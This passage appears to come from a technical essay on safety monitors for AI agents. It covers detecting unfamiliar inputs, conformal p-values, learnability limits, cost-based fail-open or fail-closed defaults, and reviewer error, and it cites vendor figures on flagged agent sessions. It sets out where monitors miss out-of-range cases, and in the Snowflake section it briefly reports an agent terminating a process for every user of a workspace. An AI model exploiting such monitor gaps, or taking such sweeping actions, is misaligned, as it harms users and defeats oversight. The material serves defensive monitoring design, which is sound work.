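The constant *T* is usually 1. Suppose one case has raw scores of 5 and 1, and another has 1 and −3. The scores differ by 4 in each case, so the largest probability is 98.2% in both, but their energies are −5.02 and −1.02. The second case has the higher energy because both its raw scores are lower. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) treats high energy as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

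An unfamiliar input can get low energy if it raises one raw score. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models and found that detectors based on the models' outputs, including the energy score, accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. Switching to energy doesn't help a monitor that computes only one raw score, because there is no second score to add information.

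### Distance and disagreement

A neural network converts an input into a list of internal numbers, called features, before it computes the raw scores. The Mahalanobis detector, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), measures how far these features lie from the centre of the nearest class in the training data:

*d* = minₖ (*h* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*ₖ).

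Here *h* is the list of features, *μ*ₖ is the average list for class *k*, and *C* describes how much the features vary, separately and together. Suppose two unrelated features have variances of 1 and 25. A case that differs from the nearest class average by 5 in only the first feature has *d* = 25. The same difference in only the second feature gives *d* = 1, because that feature often varies by that much. The formula assumes that the features in each class follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, with the same *C* for every class. A later version first treats each list of features as a vector and rescales it to a fixed length. *MahaVar* (2026) describes this as a way to make the assumption fit better.

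Mahalanobis distance can't identify an unfamiliar case if the network never learned the features that set it apart. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training hadn't required it to distinguish cats from dogs, and their features overlapped so much that the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. A guard model trained to separate insults from harmless remarks may likewise lack the features needed to detect an unfamiliar subject.

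Even when useful features exist, irrelevant ones can obscure them. Keeping only the most informative combinations of features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images themselves to choose those combinations, and a choice that helped with one set of images made detection worse on others. Detection improved only slowly as models got larger.

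An ensemble offers another signal. Developers train several versions of the monitor, for example from different random starting points, and measure how much their predictions differ. If *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, then

disagreement = *H*(average prediction) − average *H*(each prediction).

Suppose two versions predict probabilities of harm of 95% and 5%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each prediction alone has about 0.29 bits, so the disagreement is about 0.71 bits. If both versions predict 50%, the average also has an entropy of 1 bit, but the disagreement is zero. The disagreement therefore distinguishes cases where every version is uncertain from cases where the versions have learned different things.

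Versions trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. More data from familiar conditions makes this worse, because the versions' outputs become more alike on all inputs, including unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues illustrated this with a related method that represents uncertainty about the weights of a network's last layer. As they added training data, detection of unfamiliar images deteriorated towards the level of a single model. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for every verdict.

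### Conformal p-values

All these detectors need a threshold, and a distance of 25 or an energy of −1.02 doesn't reveal how rare such a value is. Conformal p-values convert any detector's score into a rank with a known false-alarm rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, set out the standard method. Developers train the detector, run it on *n* calibration cases from inside the range that they kept out of training, and compare each new case with them:

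*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme) / (*n* + 1).

If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as extreme as the new case's score, then *p* = (1 + 4)/1000 = 0.5%, where the extra 1 counts the new case itself. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, apart from ties, so it has a 0.5% chance of being among the five most extreme. A rule that flags every case with *p* ≤ 1% therefore flags at most 1% of cases from that distribution on average, whatever detector produced the scores.

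A p-value of 0.5% means that only one in-range case in 200 would look this extreme, not that the case has a 0.5% chance of being in range. How many out-of-range cases look equally extreme depends on the detector, and the method doesn't guarantee any particular number. An unfamiliar case with an ordinary score gets an ordinary p-value. The size of the calibration set also limits how small *p* can be. With 99 calibration cases, *p* can't go below 1%, so a rule that flags only smaller values would never flag anything.

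The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets that developers might have drawn, but they have only one. With 999 calibration cases and a 1% threshold, the true false-alarm rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of such sets. Bates and colleagues derived adjusted p-values for developers who need more assurance. These developers choose a probability, such as 90%, that their own set will satisfy the guarantee, but the adjustment usually makes the detector less sensitive.

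Sharing one calibration set also causes problems when operators combine many p-values to test whether today's traffic as a whole has changed, because an unlucky set distorts every p-value in the same direction. Fisher's test, a common way to combine independent p-values, should raise a false alarm 5% of the time at its usual setting. Bates and colleagues calculated that this rate approaches 20.5% when new cases outnumber calibration cases three to one and both numbers are large.

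### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong verdicts

A more basic objection to all these detectors is that they flag unfamiliar inputs, while the operator cares about wrong verdicts. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, illustrated the difference by brightening photographs. The first increase in brightness cut an image classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that rejected all the photographs brightened by that amount would have discarded about four correct answers for every wrong one.

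They then simulated a perfect detector that flagged every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. In 18 tests with images from entirely new classes, it typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. The detector missed a larger share in tests with altered images and deliberate attacks.

Unflagged errors on familiar cases are less alarming within a validated range, because the measured error rates already include them. The detector is meant to identify cases where those rates no longer apply, so it must compare new cases with the validated range, not just with the training data. For example, PolyGuard's training data included Arabic, but the model still made many errors on Arabic statements. A detector that measures distance from the training data could classify those statements as familiar. Calibrating the detector only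 on conditions in which the monitor has passed its tests avoids part of this problem.

Later critics have developed the objection in different ways. Li and colleagues argue that developers often want a model to cope with modest changes, such as noisy images, and that flagging these changes defeats that purpose. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different check for aircraft that use cameras to land. An image may look normal and lead to a confident output even though the internal features the network normally relies on are absent. The proposed check discards the output when those features are missing.

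Guérin and colleagues judge a detector by how many of the classifier's errors it catches. By this measure, the best of the six detectors they compared was one that draws boxes around the features of the training data, though it didn't stand out at recognizing unfamiliar images. When they left the classifier's training mistakes out of the examples of normal data used to build that detector, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no extra false alarms. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard, under which a good detector rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the inputs are familiar.

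An operator can apply this standard by collecting labelled cases, running the monitor on them and counting how many wrong verdicts the detector flags. The standard is a better measure than unfamiliarity, but it works only for conditions from which the operator has labelled cases. Training on examples of unfamiliar input has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third class, "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of that class. It put bottles and cans into the third class, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines and keyboards. In another experiment, they trained a network to give uncertain predictions on a large set of outside images, and its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

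### What the learnability results rule out

Better engineering can't remove every such failure. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable for a family of situations if one algorithm, as its training data grows, gets as close as desired to the best possible detector for each situation, at a rate that holds for the whole family.

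"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that detection isn't learnable if the family of possible problems includes every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. In some of these combinations, an input could belong to either distribution. The best detector accepts such ambiguous inputs if unfamiliar inputs are rare and rejects them if unfamiliar inputs are common. The training examples contain no unfamiliar inputs, so they can't show how common those inputs are.

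Removing the overlap doesn't necessarily help. A second theorem covers situations in which no input can be both familiar and unfamiliar. Detection is still not learnable under three assumptions:

- the available detectors have limited complexity, in the technical sense of a finite VC dimension, as ordinary neural networks of a fixed size do;
- for any given input, at least one of the available detectors would flag it;
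- there is no upper limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept.

A finite set of examples is compatible with many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar cases, and the examples alone can't determine which is right. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, a measure of how well a detector ranks cases, so judging a detector only by its rankings doesn't avoid the problem.

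The theorems do not rule out detectors that work in narrower circumstances. Fang and colleagues showed that, in the setting without overlap, a standard type of neural network can learn detection if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible texts of up to 10,000 tokens is finite, but so large that the result offers little practical reassurance.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found a more useful condition, which is that every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance from every familiar one. If a detector then accepts only inputs within that distance of a training example, it never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as training examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on public benchmarks partly because the benchmark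 data have properties of this kind. An operator can't confirm that this gap exists for kinds of input that nobody has collected yet.

The results therefore rule out a detector that is trained only on familiar cases and works for every kind of departure. A detector may still be possible for departures that developers can specify in advance, and the results don't apply to a rule that counts tokens.

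### What an imperfect detector leaves unnoticed

Suppose 2% of a monitor's cases are out of range, and a detector catches 70% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 cases, 2,000 are out of range. The detector flags 1,400 of these and misses 600. It also flags 4,900 of the 98,000 in-range cases. Only 1,400 of its 6,300 flags, or about 22%, are correct, because in-range cases are so much more common.

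An explicit check can improve these figures. Suppose that, as in the German example, half of the departures are of a kind that a simple rule catches 99% of the time, and that the rule never flags an in-range case. The rule catches 990 cases, and if the detector still catches 70% of the remaining 1,010, it adds 707.

| Out of 100,000 cases | Detector alone | Explicit check, then detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
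| Out-of-range cases noticed | 1,400 | 1,697 |
| Out-of-range cases missed | 600 | 303 |
| In-range cases flagged | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 22% | about 26% |
| Share of all traffic out of range and unnoticed | 0.6% | about 0.3% |

The explicit check halves the number of out-of-range cases that go unnoticed, but it hardly reduces the share of flags that are wrong, because nearly all wrong flags come from the statistical detector.

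The 5% is more dependable than the 70%, because developers can measure it on ordinary traffic or set it with conformal p-values. The 70% comes from whatever out-of-range examples they could collect, and the rate could be far lower on new kinds of out-of-range cases.

With the detector alone, a fail-closed default would stop the 1,400 out-of-range cases that the detector flagged, along with 4,900 in-range cases that it flagged by mistake. A fail-open default would let all 6,300 through. Neither default affects the 600 out-of-range cases that the detector missed, which get the monitor's ordinary verdict.

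## Choosing the default from costs and base rates

When a detector flags a case as out of range, the system can allow it, block it or send it to a reviewer. The best choice depends on the probability *p* that the case is harmful and on how bad each kind of mistake is. A default applies to a whole group of cases, so *p* is the base rate of harmful cases within that group, for example among all commands the monitor's developers never tested.

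Suppose that a miss costs 10,000, a wrong block costs 20 and a review costs 5. The unit could be dollars or minutes of work, as long as all three costs use the same one. Correct decisions cost nothing, and for now the reviewer is always right. The average cost per case is then

- 10,000*p* for allowing,
- 20(1 − *p*) for blocking,
- 5 for reviewing.

Allowing costs less than a review if 10,000*p* < 5, which means *p* below 0.05%. Blocking costs less than a review if 20(1 − *p*) < 5, which means *p* above 75%. The system should review everything in between, including some cases that are probably harmful. At *p* = 60%, for example, four cases in ten are harmless, so a block costs 8 on average, while a review costs 5.

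Without a reviewer, the choice is between 10,000*p* and 20(1 − *p*), which are equal at

*p* = 20/(20 + 10,000), or about 0.2%.

The system should therefore block a case that has a 99% chance of being harmless, because the 1% chance of losing 10,000 outweighs the 99% chance of losing 20.

### Chow's rule

The idea of assigning a separate cost to "cannot decide" comes from engineering work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. Chow (1970) then gave what is now called Chow's rule. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, state the general form, in which a classifier abstains if the expected cost of the best available verdict exceeds the cost of abstaining.

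Chow's 1970 paper gave every error the same cost. If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs *c*, a classifier with two possible verdicts should

- return "harmless" if *p* < *c*,
- abstain if *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*,
- return "harmful" if *p* > 1 − *c*.

With *c* = 0.2, the rule abstains when the probability is between 20% and 80%. At *c* = 0.5 or more, abstaining is never better than choosing the likelier verdict, because that verdict is wrong at most half the time. Later researchers extended the rule to errors with unequal costs. In the example above, the lower limit falls to 0.05% because a miss costs 500 times as much as a wrong block.

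*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule requires knowing only whether *p* is above or below each limit, not its exact value. With *c* = 0.2, a probability of 88% leads to the same decision as one of 96%. This helps less when the limits are as low as 0.05%, because a team would have to label about 6,000 cases from a group and find no harmful one to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.05% of the group are harmful.

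Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the probability estimates contain errors, other rules can achieve a better trade-off between errors and rejections. It proposes a separate threshold for each class.

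One common error has a simple correction. Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, although harmful ones are rare in use, so its score overstates the probability of harm. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the adjustment for a new base rate, which is easiest to write in odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate).

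Suppose a case scores 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) and half the training cases were harmful (odds of 1 to 1). If only 1 case in 10,000 is harmful in use, the odds that this case is harmful fall to 9 to 9,999, so *p* is about 0.09%. Without a reviewer, the system should allow the case despite its score.

The correction assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless cases have changed, and that the cases in each group still look as they did in training. An unfamiliar kind of case breaks that assumption.

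### Reviewers who miss harmful cases

Real reviewers approve some harmful cases. If they approve a share *m* of them, a review costs 5 + 10,000*mp* on average. This still assumes that they never block a harmless case.

| *p* | Allow | Block | Review, no misses | Review, half missed | Review, 85% missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 1 | 20.00 | 5 | 5.50 | 5.85 |
| 0.15% | 15 | 19.97 | 5 | 12.50 | 17.75 |
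| 0.25% | 25 | 19.95 | 5 | 17.50 | 26.25 |
| 1% | 100 | 19.80 | 5 | 55 | 90 |
| 80% | 8,000 | 4 | 5 | 4,005 | 6,805 |

If reviewers miss half of the harmful cases, review is better than allowing only when 5 + 5,000*p* < 10,000*p*, or *p* > 0.1%. It is better than blocking only when 5 + 5,000*p* < 20(1 − *p*), or *p* is below about 0.3%. The range in which review is the best option therefore shrinks from 0.05%–75% to 0.1%–0.3%. A case with a 1% chance of harm should now be blocked, though it would go to review if reviewers were perfect.

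If reviewers miss 85%, review is better than allowing only when the probability is above 0.33%, and better than blocking only when it is below 0.18%. No probability satisfies both conditions, so review is never the best option. The system should allow cases with a probability below about 0.2% and block those above it.

Review is most likely to be worthwhile when the probability of harm is 0.2%, where allowing and blocking both cost about 20 per case. At that probability, reviewers who catch a share *q* of harmful cases save 20*q* per case and cost 5, so they must catch at least a quarter to be worth consulting at any probability. In general, the share they catch must exceed roughly the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrong block. Raising the cost of a miss barely changes that minimum, but it lowers the probabilities at which review is worthwhile.

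The assumption that reviewers never block harmless cases favours review. If the reviewers who miss half of harmful cases also block 10% of harmless ones, the average cost of a review rises by about 2, and the range in which review is worthwhile narrows to 0.14%–0.26%.

Doctors face the same three-way choice when they decide whether to treat a patient, withhold treatment or order a test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the higher one, and test only if it is between them. A less reliable test is worthwhile over a narrower range of probabilities, as is a less reliable reviewer.

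Mungan objects in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that this model gives the test a fixed accuracy. Many tests return a number, and a doctor who already suspects the disease can act on a lower one. Ignoring this makes testing look less useful than it is.

The objection applies to reviewers too, because a person can be stricter with a more suspicious group of cases. Suppose the reviewers who miss half of harmful cases can switch to a stricter standard, under which they miss 20% but also block 20% of harmless cases. Strict review costs about 9 + 2,000*p*, which is less than lenient review costs when *p* is above 0.13% and less than blocking costs when *p* is below 0.55%. Review is therefore worthwhile when *p* is between 0.1% and 0.55%. Assuming a single miss rate would have put the upper limit at 0.3%.

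### Measuring the costs from one starting point

The 0.2% line follows from a general formula:

*p* = *B*/(*B* + *M*).

Here *B* is the extra cost of blocking a harmless case compared with allowing it, and *M* is the extra cost of allowing a harmful case compared with blocking it. Each is a difference between two costs, so errors arise when those two costs are measured from different starting points.

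Elkan found such a mistake in a widely used set of German credit data. Its cost table assigned a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to turning away a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to all other outcomes. But a bank that turns a customer away has the same amount of money whether or not the customer would have repaid. The 1 was a lost profit, so the table should instead count it as a gain from lending to a customer who repays.

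Someone estimating the losses from a monitor's errors could also count the same loss twice. Suppose the 20 is the value of the work that a wrong block prevents. If they count it both as a gain from allowing the work and as a loss from blocking it, *B* becomes 40 and the line moves from 0.2% to 0.4%. Elkan recommends recording every outcome as a gain or loss relative to the situation just before the decision.

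The costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit-card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, since this may prevent further fraud, and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, since this annoys the customer. It loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. So the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud exceeds 15.5%, and a $10,000 payment if the chance exceeds 2.1%.

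A coding agent's monitor could likewise have one default for deletions in a scratch folder and another for deletions in a company's live database, where a wrong guess does far more harm.

### When nobody knows the probability

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "ambiguity rejection", for familiar cases that are hard to decide, from "novelty rejection", for unfamiliar ones. Chow's rule handles only ambiguity because it needs a trustworthy probability *p*, which the monitor can't provide for an unfamiliar case.

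Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007), in *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions*, warn that the costs and the mix of cases may both have changed since training.

A team that can't give a single value for *p* may still be able to give a range. Suppose it believes that between 0.01% and 5% of its out-of-range cases are harmful, and that it has no reviewers. Decision theory has two rules for this situation.

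The rule of worst-case cost, or minimax cost, selects the option whose highest cost anywhere in the range is lowest. Each option's cost is linear in *p*, so its highest value is always at one end of the range. Allowing costs 1 per case at *p* = 0.01% and 500 at *p* = 5%, while blocking costs about 20 and 19 at the same points. The worst case is 500 for allowing and about 20 for blocking, so the rule selects blocking.

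Minimax regret compares each option with the best option at the same *p*. Regret is the extra cost of not choosing the best option.

| | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of allowing | 1 | 500 |
| Cost of blocking | 20 | 19 |
| Regret of allowing | 0 | 481 |
| Regret of blocking | 19 | 0 |

The largest regret is 481 for allowing and 19 for blocking, so this rule favours blocking too.

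The answer changes if the team can undo the action. Suppose it keeps backups, so a miss costs only 100. Allowing then costs at most 5 and blocking costs 20, so worst-case cost favours allowing. Regret also favours allowing, which is cheaper at both ends of the range and so has no regret, while blocking has a regret of 20 at the low end and 14 at the high end. The allow-or-block line has moved to 20/120, or 16.7%, which is above the whole range, so the team no longer needs to know where in the range *p* lies.

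The two rules can disagree. If a miss costs 600, allowing costs at most 30 and blocking at most 20, so worst-case cost favours blocking. But the largest regret from allowing is 11, at the high end of the range, while the largest regret from blocking is almost 20, at the low end, so minimax regret favours allowing.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) gives a reason to prefer regret in such cases. The worst case can depend on costs that the decision doesn't affect. For a planner choosing how many power stations to build, for example, the worst-case scenario may be the one with expensive hydrogen infrastructure, which costs the same whatever the planner builds. Regret cancels such costs because they fall equally on every option within a scenario, which is useful when they are hard to estimate. In a simulation of random problems, minimax regret also had the lower average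 cost, though it may not for a particular problem.

With only two options, minimax regret gives the same answer as treating the midpoint of the range as the true *p*. This is because regret is proportional to the distance between *p* and the allow-or-block line, so the larger regret is at the end of the range further from the line. The midpoint of 0.01% and 5% is about 2.5%, far above the 0.2% line.

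But a midpoint of 2.5% depends almost entirely on the upper limit. Replacing the lower limit of 1 in 10,000 with 1 in a million would hardly change it. Someone who thinks in multiples would choose 0.22%, which is about 22 times larger than 0.01% and 22 times smaller than 5%. That value makes the choice of default nearly a toss-up. Minimax regret therefore leans towards the pessimistic end when the range covers several orders of magnitude, even though it looks neutral.

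Minimizing worst-case cost favors blocking even more strongly. With no limit on *p*, every case could be harmful, so this rule always chooses the mistake with the lower cost, which here means blocking. *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions* addresses the same problem in classifier design by limiting the possible base rates before finding the worst case, but those limits need their own justification.

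Labelled cases can provide an upper limit on the rate of harmful cases. If a team labels 60 out-of-range cases and finds none harmful, the upper 95% bound is about 5%, which could be the source of the limit in this example. After about 770 cases with none harmful, the bound would be 0.39%, the midpoint of the range would fall to the 0.2% line, and minimax regret would begin to favour allowing. Worst-case cost would begin to favour allowing at about 1,500 cases, when the bound itself reaches 0.2%. The choice between fail-open and fail-closed can therefore depend on how many cases have been labelled, even if the true rate is the same and none of the labelled cases is harmful.

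If reviewers are always right, a review costs 5 whatever *p* is, and both rules lead to review. If they miss half of harmful cases, a review costs as much as 255 per case when *p* is 5%, and both rules lead to blocking again. Reviewers' miss rate on familiar cases may not hold for unfamiliar ones, so the team may be as unsure about *m* as about *p*.

### The same decision at 20,000 cases a day

A default's cost per case can look small even when the total disruption is large. Suppose a monitor receives 20,000 out-of-range cases a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. A fail-closed default stops 2 harmful cases and 19,998 harmless ones. At the costs above, the wrong blocks would cost about 400,000 a day, while letting every case through would cost 20,000. Sending every case to a perfect reviewer would cost 100,000, which at this base rate is still more than the harm it would prevent.

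These figures agree with Chow's rule, because 0.01% is well below the 0.2% line. But 0.01% is also at the bottom of the range for which both cautious rules recommended blocking. If the true rate is 0.01%, blocking costs 380,000 a day more than letting everything through. If the true rate is 5%, there are 1,000 harmful cases a day, and a fail-open default costs about 9.6 million a day more than blocking.

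Because the stakes are high, the team should estimate the true rate of harmful cases by reviewing a random sample. Reviewing 1,500 cases costs 7,500. At a true rate of 5%, the sample would contain about 75 harmful cases, and reviewers who miss half of them would still find about 38. At 0.01%, it would most likely contain none. One day's sample can therefore distinguish 5% from 0.01%, but it can't reliably distinguish 0.1% from 0.3%.

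The sample has to include cases that the default blocked. If the system discards those cases unexamined, the team loses the evidence that could show a fail-closed default to be a mistake, and may keep blocking harmless work for years. A fail-open default lets harm happen, but people sometimes notice that harm.

The calculation also assumes that the 19,998th wrong block does the same damage as the first. It probably does more, because people who face blocks all day may switch the monitor off, which exposes them to the harm in the familiar cases as well.

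Real figures on how much flagged agent work is harmful are scarce. Snowflake, a company that sells cloud software for storing and analysing data, built a detector that examines the whole sequence of an AI agent's actions for dangerous activity. Its staff reviewed 610 sessions that the detector had flagged in the company's own data:

| Outcome of the review | Sessions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
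| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Much of the authorised work was security reviews, permission checks and similar tasks, which involve the same steps as an attack. Snowflake found that neither the type of action nor the model's confidence could make up for missing context.

Blocking can cost less than letting sessions through even when 92 of every 100 flags are wrong. If all 21 confirmed sessions would have cost 10,000 each, letting the 610 through would cost 210,000, while blocking them all would cost less than 12,000. If only the confirmed sessions are counted as harmful, blocking costs less as long as a miss costs more than about 560. If the candidates and the unresolved sessions were harmful too, that threshold would fall to about 230.

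These are internal figures from the vendor, Snowflake, which warns against reading them as the detector's accuracy in production. They cover only sessions the detector flagged, so they don't show how many dangerous sessions it missed. Some of the confirmed cases were attempts that something else had already blocked, so missing them would not have done the full harm of a miss. The flagged sessions may also have been within the detector's validated range. The figures illustrate how the base rate of dangerous sessions can be hundreds of times higher after a flag than in ordinary traffic.

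Snowflake gives some indication of that ordinary rate in another account of its detector. Its staff analysed about 12,000 agent trajectories, or sequences of actions, from the company's engineers, and the detector flagged three people. Two were doing ordinary software development that resembled a network scan. In the third case, an agent had terminated a process for every user of a cloud workspace. Three language models also checked every trajectory, flagged or not, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed.

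One harmful trajectory in 12,000 would be close to the 1 in 10,000 assumed above. A single event is weak evidence, compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 470,000 to 1 in 2,200, but even the highest of these rates is below the 0.2% threshold. At that company and with these costs, blocking all such traffic by default would do more harm than it prevented. The figure isn't a basis for choosing a default for new tools or for people outside the company, whose work the trial didn't include.

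### How far an error in each input moves the decision

The cost of a wrong block is the easiest input to measure, because a team can record how long people or agents take to get past a block and how often they give up. The cost of a review is mostly the reviewer's time plus the delay to harmless work. To measure the reviewers' miss rate, the team can mix known harmful cases into the review queue and count how many the reviewers approve. The table below varies one input at a time and gives the range in which consulting reviewers is worthwhile. Reviewers miss half of harmful cases unless a row gives another miss rate.

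| Change | Allow-or-block line | Range in which review pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.20% | 0.10%–0.30% |
| A miss costs 1,000 | 1.96% | 1.0%–2.9% |
| A miss costs 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.01%–0.03% |
| A wrong block costs 10 | 0.10% | none |
| A wrong block costs 40 | 0.40% | 0.10%–0.69% |
| A review costs 2.50 | 0.20% | 0.05%–0.35% |
| A review costs 10 | 0.20% | none |
| Reviewers miss 25% | 0.20% | 0.07%–0.60% |
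| Reviewers miss 75% | 0.20% | none |

The decision to use reviewers is sensitive to the cost estimates. Doubling the cost of a review, or halving the cost of a wrong block, would make these reviewers not worth using. The choice between allowing and blocking is less sensitive. Doubling the cost of a wrong block only doubles the break-even value of *p*, and an estimate of *p* = 0.01% could be too low by a factor of 19 without changing the decision.

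Mistakes close to the line also cost little. At *p* = 0.25%, allowing by mistake costs only 5 more per case than blocking, while at 5% it costs 481 more. So a team gains little by refining an estimate that is already near the line, and should first check that the estimate isn't wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Errors that large are most likely in estimates of the cost of a miss and the base rate of out-of-range cases. The average cost of a miss can depend almost entirely on rare disasters. Suppose 99 misses in 100 cost 100 each, the cost of restoring a file from backup, and the other costs a million. The average is about 10,100. A team that reviews 50 past misses has a 61% chance of finding no disaster. If it finds none, it would estimate the cost at 100 and set the line at 16.7%, which is more than 80 times too high. Its records would then appear to support a fail-open default for almost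 everything.

Past incidents are a poor guide unless the team also asks what the worst plausible miss would destroy and whether anyone could restore it. Separating reversible actions from irreversible ones helps more than refining the average from past incidents, because the team can then set a separate default for each group.

Comparing the two errors is also difficult because, as Franc and colleagues note, their harms may have different units. A wrong block wastes minutes, while a miss may expose patients' medical records, and there is no standard way to convert one into the other. A team that can't weigh them directly can still work out what its preferred default implies. If it wants to fail closed on cases of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, it is treating one miss as at least as bad as 9,999 wrong blocks. The people whom either error would affect can judge whether that ratio is fair.

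## Setting the threshold for abstaining

A team that can't quantify the harm of a miss can still decide how many misses it will tolerate. Chow's rule uses the penalties assigned to errors and abstentions to set the threshold for abstaining, but Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that in many applications nobody can sensibly quantify those penalties. With their method, a user chooses a tolerable error rate instead, and an algorithm calculates how often the classifier must abstain to meet it.

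In selective classification, a classifier gives its verdict if its confidence score reaches a cut-off and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and the selective error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the cut-off lowers coverage. It also lowers the error rate, provided that wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage for every cut-off. The confidence score doesn't have to be a true probability, because the curve depends only on how the score ranks the cases.

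El-Yaniv and Wiener introduced this framework in 2010. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), they showed that with perfectly clean labels and a finite set of candidate classifiers, a selective classifier can avoid all errors while its coverage approaches 100% as the data grow. Real labels contain mistakes, so a team has to choose a trade-off between errors and coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two options, which are to fix the error rate and maximise coverage, or to fix the coverage and minimise errors. Fixing the coverage suits a team whose reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases a day.

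### Choosing a cut-off from labelled cases

To fix the error rate, a team can proceed as follows:

1. Set aside labelled cases that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Fix the tolerated error rate and an acceptable chance, *δ*, that the guarantee turns out to be false.
3. List the candidate cut-offs and count the errors at each.
4. Calculate an exact binomial upper bound on each true error rate, using *δ* divided by the number of candidates.
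5. Among the cut-offs whose bound is within the tolerance, take the one with the highest coverage, and report that coverage.

Step 4 divides *δ* because every bound has some chance of being too low, and a search for the best cut-off is more likely to pick one whose bound is too low. With the division, the chance that any of the bounds is too low stays below *δ*. Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the number of candidates by repeatedly halving the range they search, so 5,000 labelled cases require only 13 bounds.

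They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a classifier that was 93.5% accurate when it answered everything. With a tolerated error rate of 1% and *δ* at 0.1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a tolerance of 5%, it answered 96%.

A single error-rate target doesn't work for a monitor of rare harm. If 1 case in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that allows everything is wrong 0.01% of the time and meets a 1% target without ever abstaining. Misses and false alarms therefore need separate bounds, and the monitor needs a lower and an upper cut-off between which it abstains, as in Chow's rule.

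The numbers in this example are invented. A monitor has scored 1,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless cases. The team will accept allowing 2% of harmful cases and blocking 1% of harmless ones. The team sets *δ* at 5% and tries five cut-offs on each side, so each of the ten bounds gets a 0.5% share of *δ*.

| Allow below | Harmful cases allowed | Upper bound on miss rate | Harmless cases allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
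| 0.05 | 2 | 0.9% | 2,900 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 1.4% | 3,400 |
| 0.20 | 11 | 2.3% | 3,640 |
| 0.30 | 19 | 3.3% | 3,760 |
| 0.40 | 34 | 5.2% | 3,830 |

| Block from | Harmless cases blocked | Upper bound on false-alarm rate | Harmful cases blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 4 | 0.3% | 560 |
| 0.90 | 12 | 0.6% | 690 |
| 0.80 | 22 | 0.9% | 820 |
| 0.70 | 38 | 1.4% | 880 |
| 0.60 | 70 | 2.4% | 920 |

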